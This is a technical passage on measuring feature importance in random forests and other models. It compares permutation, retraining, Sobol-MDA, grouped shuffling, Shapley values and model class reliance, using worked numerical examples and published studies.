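They tested the scores on their ten-feature formula, using ten tables of 200 rows. Retraining and conditional shuffling gave roughly the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models, and both ranked the correlated pair lower. By the formulas above, x₁ and x₂ should get about a fifth of the score of x₃, which has the same coefficient. They fall below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. Dividing by the leftover variance would undo this reduction, but the leftover variance of near-copies is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any estimation error.

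### Bike rentals

Hooker and Mentch compared OOB scores with refit importance on real data. They used randomForest to predict the logarithm of the number of bikes rented each hour from 14 features. To calculate refit importance, they shuffled each feature in turn and grew a new forest each time. Many features had similar ranks under both methods, but temperature ranked high by OOB score and low by refit importance.

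The public version of these data also has a "feels-like" temperature, the month and the season, so a forest refitted without the thermometer reading can probably get most of the same information from them. Temperature's low refit rank doesn't show that the original forest made no use of it. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst who selects features by OOB score might keep temperature and discard the year, possibly harming later analysis. They don't report training forests on the features selected this way, so the size of any harm is unknown.

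### Retraining matters more than how the feature is removed

In *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, Bladen and Cutler (2024) either shuffled a column or set all its values to the average. They did this either to new rows, keeping the model, or to the training rows, refitting it. The combinations give four scores, which they compared with the true coefficients and with t-statistics (each estimated coefficient divided by its standard error).

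With six independent features, everything agreed. They then adapted the twelve-feature design from Strobl and colleagues, raising the correlation among the first four features to 0.95, and fitted a linear regression to 1,000 rows. The measures now formed two blocks:

- the coefficients and both scores that keep the model;
- the t-statistics and both scores that refit it.

The average correlation between measures was 1.00 within each block and about 0.7 between the blocks. Shuffling and removing features are therefore nearly interchangeable, but refitting the model gives different results from keeping it.

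The match with t-statistics follows from the algebra of least squares. The square of a feature's t-statistic equals the rise in total squared error on the training rows when that feature is deleted, divided by the estimated noise variance.

A correlation of 0.7 also makes the two blocks seem closer than they are. x₁ and x₅ have the same coefficient, but the other features predict about 93% of the variance of x₁. On the square-root scale that Bladen and Cutler use for their scores, the refit score of x₁ should therefore be only about a quarter of the score of x₅.

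Random forests showed the same two blocks, except that the OOB score, which is computed without refitting the model, had a correlation of 0.98 with the t-statistics and only 0.70 with the coefficients. In the ten-feature experiment, by contrast, OOB scores had rated the correlated pair too high. Bladen and Cutler attribute the match with the t-statistics to the OOB score testing trees one at a time, while their other scores test the whole forest. Dividing by the standard error, as randomForest does by default, could also contribute, since it makes the score resemble a t-statistic. When they added much more noise to the outcome, the OOB score agreed least consistently with the other measures, and they suggest using validation rows instead.

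### What retraining can't show about the original model

Suppose one school's forest splits on age and never on date of birth, and another school's forest does the reverse. Deleting age and retraining would not reduce either forest's accuracy, so the refit importance of age is zero for both, even though the first forest depends completely on age.

Refit importance depends on the table and the training procedure, and the original model matters only as the baseline. It shows whether other features could replace the removed feature, so it is good evidence about claim (c), that the feature holds information the others lack. A clear rise in error also implies that the original forest used the feature, because deleting a column that no tree splits on would change nothing except the random draws. But if error does not rise, that is no evidence that the forest ignored the feature.

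The random draws also cause a practical problem. The two forests consist of different trees, so their errors differ somewhat by chance, and removing one feature among many may change the error by less than that.

### Removing a feature from trees that already exist

Growing a new forest for every feature is slow. Bénard and colleagues designed a method called Sobol-MDA to estimate the same loss of accuracy using the existing trees. It targets the total Sobol index, the first of the three parts of the permutation score's limit, and leaves out the other two. For each tree, it works as follows:

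1. Send the training rows and the OOB rows down the tree. At a split on the feature, ignore the question and send the row both ways. At any other split, proceed as usual.
2. A row may now end up in several leaves. For each OOB row, find the training rows that ended up in the same set of leaves.
3. Average the outcomes of those training rows. This is the tree's new prediction for the OOB row.

If no training row shares the set of leaves of the row being predicted, the method goes back up the tree one level at a time until some do. It then averages each row's new predictions over the trees for which that row is out-of-bag (OOB) and calculates the forest's squared error. The score is the increase over the ordinary OOB error, divided by the outcome's variance.

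The school's example tree splits on age at 7 and then splits the younger pupils on shoe size at 29. Without the shoe-size split, all the younger pupils get the same prediction, which is "no" if most younger pupils in the training data can't read. (The original method is for regression and uses averages, which majority votes replace here.) The tree then misclassifies C and H, so it makes two errors, the same number as with the split.

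Ignoring age instead sends every pupil into both the "age 7 or over" leaf and one of the two shoe-size leaves. Pupils on the same side of size 29 share both leaves, so the tree now separates the whole school by shoe size. If most training pupils with smaller feet can't read and most of the others can, the tree again makes two errors. Each feature therefore scores zero, because the tree is just as accurate using only the other.

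Retraining takes time proportional to M × p² × n × log²(n), where M is the number of trees, p the number of features and n the number of rows. Sobol-MDA takes time proportional to M × n × log³(n). Its formula doesn't include p because a row passes through only about log(n) splits in each tree, and ignoring a feature that none of those splits use can't change the tree's prediction for that row. With 200 features and 1,000 rows, the ratio of the two formulas is in the thousands, although the actual speedup also depends on the implementations.

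Bénard and colleagues tested the method on the five-feature example with interactions, and compared it with a retraining method that Williamson and colleagues published in 2021:

| Feature | True total Sobol index | Sobol-MDA | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| x₄, x₅ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Both gave the right order, which the permutation scores had not, but the retraining results varied more between repetitions.

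The difference was much larger in the simulation with 200 features in five correlated groups. Sobol-MDA ranked the five informative features as the top five 90% of the time. The forest-vote score did so 33% of the time, and retraining never did. Bénard and colleagues attribute retraining's poor result to the repeated data splitting in Williamson and colleagues' method, which leaves fewer rows for each step. The result is therefore evidence against that implementation more than against retraining in general.

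Sobol-MDA was also better at ranking these features than at measuring their importance. It gave x₁ a score of 0.035, but the true index is about 0.09, because the other 39 features in the group predict roughly 80% of the variance of x₁.

The method can also give different results from retraining when features are exact copies. If each tree consists of a single split on one of two copies, ignoring the first copy leaves half the trees with no split, and the forest's squared error rises. A retrained forest would use the other copy in every tree. Deeper trees reduce this problem when they split on both copies.

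### Removing features one after another

Recursive elimination deletes the lowest-scoring feature, grows and scores a new forest, and repeats. Ranking the features once and deleting them in that order takes less computation.

Gregorutti and colleagues argue for recalculating the scores after each deletion. In their example with two strongly correlated features and four weaker independent ones, deleting one of the correlated pair raises the limit of the other's score from 0.27 to 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, above the 0.72 of the independent features. Recursive elimination therefore keeps the remaining correlated feature until last, while a ranking fixed at the start puts it fifth of six.

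They compared the two procedures in five simulations, four of them with classifiers. These are the test errors with only five features left:

| Simulated features | Fixed ranking | Recursive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Six informative features with weak correlations | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Three large correlated groups, two of them informative | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| Four correlated groups and ten weaker independent features | 27.0% | 20.6% |
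| Twenty groups of 40, with one informative feature in each | 46.3% | 46.3% |

Recalculating importance helped most when whole groups of informative features were strongly correlated. With no limit on the number of features kept, the procedures had similar errors, but in the second simulation recursive elimination needed fewer than 20 features and the fixed ranking needed about 60.

The gap was wider on satellite images, where the task was to classify the soil type at a pixel from 36 features, which were the brightness values of nine neighbouring pixels in four spectral bands. With five features, the error was 13% with recursive elimination and 48% with a fixed ranking. The fixed ranking's first ten features never included any from one of the four bands. An earlier study by Svetnik and colleagues found the fixed ranking better on one real dataset, so recalculating the ranking may not always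 help.

Deleting one feature at a time also prevents an analyst from discarding all three identical copies of a feature when each scores zero, because the last copy left gets the full score. But which copy survives depends on chance, and each deletion produces a new forest, so the final list can't show which features the first forest used.

Feature elimination works best when the importance score reflects how much predictive information the dataset would lose without the feature. Bénard and colleagues ran elimination with several scores on real data. Sobol-MDA led to smaller errors than the permutation scores on HIV and ozone datasets, but made no significant difference on a prostate dataset.

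### Shuffling a group together

To learn what an existing forest relies on, an analyst can shuffle several features at once. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*, shuffle the group's values together among each tree's OOB rows. Each pupil gets the age, date of birth and shoe size of one other pupil, so the three values still fit together. The forest is not retrained, and the score is the rise in its error. Shuffling the two identical copies together restores the full score of 0.40, because no tree can use an intact copy.

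If the group's effect adds to the effects of the other features, the large-sample limit for regression is twice the variance of the group's contribution. In y = x₁ + x₂ + noise with a correlation of 0.9, the sum x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.8:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, keep the model | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Delete and retrain | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding the individual scores gives 4 for shuffling and 0.38 for retraining, both far too low. Hooker and Mentch point out that no set of one-feature scores determines the joint figure. They think the most reliable check is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain.

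The sum of individual scores can also be too high. In the earlier example where y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + noise and the features have a correlation of −0.9, the limit is 8 for each feature but only 1.6 for the pair, because shuffling the two together preserves their correlation, so their effects still largely cancel. Interactions have a similar effect even without correlation. If y is the product of two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, each scores 2 and so does the pair, because shuffling either one removes all the signal.

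Gregorutti and colleagues confirmed much of this with forests grown on 1,000 simulated rows. The group score equalled the sum of the individual scores for independent features with additive effects, and exceeded it for positively correlated features that all mattered. When only one feature in a correlated group had an effect, the sum was too high because the other features were also given some importance. The group score stayed about the same as the group grew from 2 to 16 features.

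### Breast-cancer data

Scikit-learn's worked example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* uses a dataset with many overlapping measurements of breast tumours. A random forest of 100 trees classifies about 97% of test cases correctly, yet shuffling any one feature lowers its accuracy on the training rows by at most 1.2 percentage points. On the test rows, the changes in accuracy look like chance.

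The low scores are compatible with the high accuracy, though the example describes them as contradictory. Each score measures the effect of losing one feature while other features that can substitute for it stay intact.

The remedy in the example is to cluster the features and keep one from each cluster:

1. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of features, and treat pairs with strong correlations, positive or negative, as close together.
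2. Merge the closest features and clusters step by step into a tree diagram.
3. Choose a cut-off by looking at the diagram, which determines the clusters.
4. Keep the first feature in each cluster, delete the others and train a new forest.

The new forest, refitted without the deleted features, also has a test accuracy of about 97%, so the remaining features can replace the deleted ones as a set. Importance scores from the new forest are easier to interpret because each remaining feature has fewer substitutes, but they describe only that forest. If it relies heavily on a tumour's radius, the original may have relied on the perimeter. Shuffling the features in each cluster together in the original forest would test how much that forest depends on the cluster.

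### How the choice of groups changes the answer

The scikit-learn example uses a cut-off chosen by eye, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different one. In the school's table, a strict cut-off would group only age and date of birth. Shuffling those two would leave shoe size intact, which the forest could still use as a proxy. A looser cut-off would add shoe size to the group, and the group's score would probably rise. But neither score would show which member of the group the forest uses. In the extreme case, a group of all the features gets a high score from any forest that predicts well.

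Shuffling a group of features together preserves the relationships among them but breaks those with features outside the group. If the group leaves out a closely related feature, shuffling can therefore still produce impossible rows, such as one that combines a five-year-old's age and date of birth with size 36 shoes.

Sometimes the question determines how to group the features. Gregorutti and colleagues wanted to predict how far aircraft travel along the runway when landing, from instrument readings recorded throughout each flight. They converted each instrument's curve into numbers describing its shape at different times and scales. Researchers can group these numbers by instrument to test which instruments matter, or by time to test which moments matter. The important periods for altitude were the last minute before touchdown and a stretch around seven minutes before touchdown, when the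 aircraft levels off for its final approach.

Larger groups also tend to score higher because they contain more information. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore divide the score by the number of features when they compare groups of different sizes, although they call the best adjustment an open question. Dividing favours compact groups, which is useful for a short list. But it brings back the dilution that grouping was meant to remove, since a group of ten exact copies would get a tenth of the score of a single column with the same information.

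Keeping one feature per cluster suits someone who wants accurate predictions from few measurements. Bénard and colleagues distinguish this goal from finding every influential feature for experts to investigate. For the second goal, they would keep two strongly correlated features on the list because they may be different physical quantities. Clusters based on pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy that involves three or more features, such as the redundancy among compactness, area and perimeter in the wheat data.

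## What a high or low score says about the trained model

Someone checking a forest that is already in use needs to know whether that forest uses shoe size, meaning either that its output changes with shoe size (claim (a)) or that its accuracy depends on shoe size (claim (b)). They don't need to know whether another forest could work without it.

### What a nonzero score proves

If no tree splits on a feature, the feature's score is exactly zero in every tree. Any nonzero score, even a negative one, therefore means that at least one tree splits on the feature and that shuffling the feature changed that tree's prediction for at least one OOB row.

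That is easy to meet, because a forest of 500 fully grown trees will almost certainly split on locker number somewhere. To support claim (b), the score has to be larger than chance could produce, and even then its size depends partly on which people are in the table.

Suppose a tree predicts "can't read" for pupils who have just arrived from abroad, predicts "can read" for everyone else, and is always right. If a share q of the pupils are new arrivals, shuffling that feature changes a pupil's value with probability 2q(1 − q). Each change makes the prediction wrong, so the feature's score, which is the drop in accuracy, is also 2q(1 − q). The feature scores 0.50 in a school where half the pupils are new and 0.02 in a school where 1% are, although the tree bases every prediction on it in both schools.

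### Why a score near zero proves little

A shuffle can correct as many predictions as it spoils. Suppose the shuffle had given pupil D a shoe size of 27, A a 28 and B a 30. The school's example tree would then have got D right and B wrong, so shoe size would have scored zero even though two of the eight predictions changed.

Overfitted splits cancel out like this on average. Suppose a linear model adds 0.3 × locker number to an otherwise good prediction, with locker number rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The useless term raises the squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. It still adds 0.09 after shuffling, so the expected score is zero even though locker number affects every prediction.

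A model can become more accurate after a feature is shuffled, which gives that feature a negative score. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes a model that treats a feature as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it. A clearly negative score is therefore a sign that the model misuses the feature, and a score of zero may mean that the model uses it well in some rows and badly in others.

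Scores for the whole forest can also miss features because of voting, as happened with the forest-vote scores of the two identical columns.

### Does behaviour on impossible rows count?

An irrelevant feature can score above zero because of a forest's predictions for impossible rows, as x₂ did in Hooker and Mentch's simulation with the tilted contours. Critics of free shuffling, including Hooker and Mentch, count this as an error. But the trees already depended on x₂ before the shuffle, so the score correctly indicated that the forest uses x₂, even though it was wrong as a measure of x₂'s relevance to the outcome.

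*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same dispute over Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A feature's Shapley value for a row is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the row's features. Calculating the expected output requires values for the features not yet revealed. The "interventional" version draws these without regard to the revealed features, much like a free shuffle. The "observational" version draws only values that go with the revealed ones, like a conditional shuffle.

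Chen and colleagues report that opponents of the interventional version object to the impossible rows, while opponents of the observational version object that it can credit features the model doesn't use. They show the second problem with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help reveal a model that depends on a sensitive feature through proxies.

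Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and test this in two cases. The first is a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, but this result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average moves the log-odds of default by exactly that amount.

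The second case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking at every list length. A different linear model, which spreads its weight over correlated genes, did about as well with the interventional ranking and took seconds to fit instead of six hours. A forest with a small mtry also spreads its splits over correlated features, which probably helps its free-shuffle scores in such searches.

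Both sides of the dispute can agree about what a forest does with a strange row. This behavior matters only if such rows will reach the forest. If one feature is calculated from the others, contradictory rows can come only from a fault or tampering. But if the school's forest is used in a country where children are taller for their age, how it classifies young children with large shoes will affect real pupils.

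Shuffling shoe size leaves each pupil's recorded outcome unchanged. The score therefore compares the model's prediction for a five-year-old in size 36 shoes with how well a five-year-old in ordinary shoes actually read, so it isn't an error rate for five-year-olds who wear that size.

Fisher and colleagues describe shuffling as an intervention and measure its effect on the model's performance, as a trial measures a treatment's effect on patients. They also show when the score reflects the effect of the treatment itself. The model must predict the true average outcome, there must be no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients with the same features, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Under these conditions, if half the patients get a treatment that raises the outcome by 1, its score is 0.5. A treatment that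 raises the outcome by 1 for half the patients and lowers it by 1 for the others also scores 0.5, provided that the features distinguish the two groups. The third condition rules out impossible rows, so the score can be interpreted causally only where the critics' objection doesn't arise.

### Three models that predict almost equally well

Suppose y = x₁, and x₂ has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. One model predicts y with x₁, another with x₂, and a third with their average.

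Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give the free-shuffle score of any linear model from its coefficients β:

score of feature j = 2βⱼ × [Cov(y, xⱼ) − Σ βₖ Cov(xₖ, xⱼ)]

The sum runs over the other features. For x₁ in the averaging model, the score is 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.99), or 0.505. The conditional scores below assume an ideal shuffle that redraws each feature from its distribution given the other.

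| Model | Squared error | Free scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.04 and 0 |
| x₂ | 0.02 | 0 and 1.98 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.005 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.02 and 0 |

All three models explain at least 98% of the outcome's variance. Free shuffling clearly shows which feature each one uses, but the conditional scores are all close to zero. In the second model, which depends entirely on x₂, they are exactly zero for both features because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. The scores of 0.04 and 0.02 would be hard to detect in practice. If the outcome also contained noise with a variance of 1, the score of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.04 in a test on 100 rows.

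A forest in which half the trees use x₁ and half use x₂ predicts like the averaging model, but its per-tree scores would be about twice as high. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree, so their method works for any type of model.

With a correlation of exactly 1, the three models would make identical predictions for every real row. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) face this problem in *ExplainerPFN* because they estimate Shapley values from a table and a model's predictions, without access to the model. They accept that the answer isn't unique and aim for values that are true to the data.

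The example also shows why stability is a doubtful test of a score. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, want explanations to stay much the same when retraining barely changes the predictions. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. If retraining turned the first model into the second, the free scores would move by 2.81 and get an index of 0.26, while the conditional scores would get 0.96. But the model would have switched features, so the free scores should change. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a supplement to tests of correctness, not a replacement.

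### How far reliance can vary among good models

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as a ratio:

model reliance = error with the feature switched / ordinary error

In the switched version, each row takes the feature's value from another row. They average the error over all n(n − 1) pairs of different rows, so the result doesn't depend on a random shuffle. For a large table, they suggest swapping values between two halves of the table to save time. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. Breiman's tripled error for vote 4 corresponds to a ratio of about 3. Reliance can also be defined as the difference between the two errors, and many of their results remain similar.

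They then consider every model of a given type whose error is at most a chosen amount above that of a reference model. They call this a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the set. If the bottom of the range is high, every model in the set relies heavily on the feature. If the top is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy.

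Scores can vary widely among accurate models. In the three-model example, when reliance is measured as a difference, linear models with a squared error of at most 0.02 have scores from about 0 to 1.98 for x₂ and from about 0 to 7.96 for x₁. The model 2x₁ − x₂ has the highest x₁ score, yet it predicts exactly as well as x₂ alone. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing from good accuracy about which of the two features a model uses.

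Separate ranges can also mislead. Both ranges here reach zero, but no good model scores zero on both features. Dong and Rudin therefore plot the scores of all the good models together, which they call a variable importance cloud. For mixtures of x₁ and x₂, the plot slopes downwards because a model that relies less on one feature relies more on the other.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Because they couldn't shuffle its inputs, they calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while predicting COMPAS's published scores about as well as their reference model did. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one such model relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Someone who has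 the forest doesn't need this assumption, because they can shuffle its inputs.

### The range for random forests

Calculating the range means searching a huge set of models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) solves this for small single trees by listing every near-optimal one. For random forests, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, start from a trained forest and rebuild it to rely on a chosen feature as much as possible:

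1. In each tree, find the splits where the chosen feature could divide the rows in exactly the same way, and use it there.
2. Group the trees that make the same predictions for every row in the table.
3. Replace each tree with the one in its group that relies most on the feature.
4. Measure the new forest's reliance.

The new forest and the old one make the same predictions on the table. Reversing the choices in steps 1 and 3 gives the lowest reliance.

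Smith and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated rows. The outcome depended on A and B in the same way as on the two coin flips, so a model needs both, and C was an exact copy of B. Shuffling A should lower any perfect model's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Shuffling B or C can lower it by anything from 0 to 50 points, depending on which of the two the model uses. The method recovered these ranges almost exactly. An exact conditional score gave only the lower end of each range, so it would be zero for B even in a forest that uses B and never C.

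On breast-tumour data, the importance of almost every feature varied widely among forests that were about 96% accurate, and for each feature there was an equally accurate forest that didn't rely on it. One forest's ranking of the tumour measurements is therefore weak evidence about which ones another forest will use.

The method works only for forests grown without bootstrap sampling, which have no OOB rows. Because it recombines a forest's existing trees, a small forest may give too narrow a range, although the estimates stabilized with a moderate number of trees. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020) agreed with a dissenting referee that the submission should have compared the method with simpler alternatives such as retraining.

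### Averaging over good models and over tables

The range depends on which rows happen to be in the table. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one 124-row table and listed the good trees for each. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. For one feature, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a model can perform well without the feature, and the second that every good model relies on it.

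They therefore calculate, for each bootstrap version, the share of good models whose reliance on the feature is at most k, and average this share over the versions. Doing this for every k gives a distribution of the feature's importance. A model that is good in many versions counts for more than one that is good in only a few.

In four simulations with known formulas, the method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but so did four other methods, including permutation scores from a random forest. A harder test checked whether an interval calculated from one table contained the true formula's reliance on a feature, measured on 500 new tables. The method's intervals did so about 95% of the time, while each competing method had at least one feature for which its interval almost never did.

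Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. The top gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of positive reliance. They describe this as evidence that good models need the gene, but the remaining 21.6% belongs to good models that don't rely on it, so the result is better evidence that the gene is worth studying.

The method requires a complete set of good models, which researchers can compute for small trees and linear models but not for forests. It also measures a property of the data rather than of one trained model, because it averages over thousands of models to remove the peculiarities of each, which are what an auditor is looking for.

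### Tests with a known answer

Simulations can test a score only against a particular definition of the truth. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, November 2026) reports a large test of this kind. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a labelled table as context and predict new rows without further training. The study compared two of them with three kinds of boosted trees (trees grown in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones) and a linear model.

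The simulated tables had four kinds of features:

- signals, which affect the outcome;
- redundant features, which affect it only through their average with a signal;
- proxies, which are correlated with a signal but have no effect;
- null features, which are unrelated to everything.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used 48 settings, with 50 tables each, that differed in the number of rows and features, the correlation and the shape of the relationship. They calculated each feature's true importance in three ways: its value when used alone, its added value given all the others, and its Shapley value. A proxy's added value should always be zero, but its value alone and its Shapley value should be above zero when there is a simple additive relationship to exploit.

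The foundation models did clearly better than boosted trees when importance meant how useful a feature is on its own. With nonlinear relationships, about 91–94% of the features they ranked highest were truly important by that definition, compared with 77–85% for boosted trees. Part of this gap may arise because the boosted trees kept settings chosen for the full table when they trained on a single feature. When importance meant what a feature adds to the others, the foundation models usually ranked the features better but were no better at picking out the important ones. The two groups performed similarly when importance was defined by Shapley values.

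The study included no random forests or permutation scores, and it judged importance estimates against importance in the population. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total error into model error, which is the gap between the true importance and the fitted model's, and estimation error. For an auditor, only estimation error is a mistake. If a forest relies on a proxy that it should have ignored, a score that shows this is useful to the auditor, but this test would count it as less accurate.

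### Planting a signal the model must use

To test whether a score detects which inputs a model uses, we need a model for which we already know the answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) create one in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by changing the training data. They replace the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original data predicts them, and then add an artificial signal, such as a watermark on every image in one class. Any model that does much better than chance must be using the added signal.

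The first step is essential. Zhou, Booth and colleagues criticise an earlier study that perfectly matched the backgrounds of animal photographs to their labels and assumed that its model used the backgrounds. They found that a model could do just as well from the animal alone. Keeping some of the original labels gives a less extreme test. If 70% are kept, the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the watermark is at most 70%.

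One study trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and various signals planted in the images, and 70% of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct attribution method should have given almost all the credit to the altered part of the image. SHAP, the best of the five methods, gave that part 69% of the credit on average when it covered 40% of the image.

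The same procedure would work for a forest. The school could shuffle its reading results, add a column that matches the shuffled results 90% of the time, and grow a forest on the altered table. On 100 new pupils, half of them readers by the new labels, guessing would reach 65% accuracy only about twice in a thousand tries, so a forest that reached it would almost certainly be using the column. The permutation score should rank that column first. Adding near-copies of the column would make the test harder, but the school would know only that the forest uses something in the group. The test evaluates the score on a new forest, so it doesn't show what the original forest uses.

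### Checking the forest itself

The simplest direct check is to list the features on which the forest splits. A feature with no splits can't affect any prediction, even for a row with an impossible combination of values. A score of zero can't establish this. The forest may still get the same information through proxies, as the model without body mass index could. A positive number of splits is much weaker evidence, even when weighted by the number of rows that reach each split, because both sides of a split may lead to the same prediction.

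Another check is to shuffle a feature and count how many predictions change, ignoring the true outcomes. Fisher and colleagues credit Datta and colleagues with a measure of this kind. It would detect the weight on locker number that the permutation score missed, and in the shuffle that gave shoe size a score of zero, it would count two changed predictions out of eight. Recording changes in the share of votes, as well as the winning class, would also detect changes in the votes of trees that other trees outvote. These are tests of claim (a), so they don't show whether the changes make the forest better or worse.

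This check also works with a conditional shuffle, which avoids impossible rows. In the three-model example, when x₂ is redrawn among rows with the same x₁, the mean squared change in output is 0.04 for the second model, even though its error stays the same. The change is zero for the first model and 0.01 for the averaging model. These changes are small, but noise in the outcome doesn't hide them, because a trained model always gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is finding rows similar enough to swap values between.

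The most informative check uses new rows in which the features are no longer related. Suppose x₁ still determines the outcome but x₂ is now unrelated to it. The squared error stays at 0 for the model that reads x₁, but rises to 0.5 for the averaging model and to 2 for the model that reads x₂. These increases equal the free-shuffle scores of x₂ in the table above. The free-shuffle score of x₂ therefore predicts how much a model's error would rise if x₂ lost its connection with everything else and nothing else changed.

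Real rows are better evidence than the forecast because they come with real outcomes. The school could test its forest on nine-year-olds with unusually small feet. If the forest wrongly predicts that many of them can't read, while doing well on other nine-year-olds, it is probably using shoe size in place of age. There may be few such pupils, and they may differ from their classmates in other ways, such as having been born very prematurely. For images, Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a cleaner comparison in which the model gets the same picture with and without the watermark. A school can likewise enter one pupil twice with different shoe sizes, but only if it already suspects shoe size.
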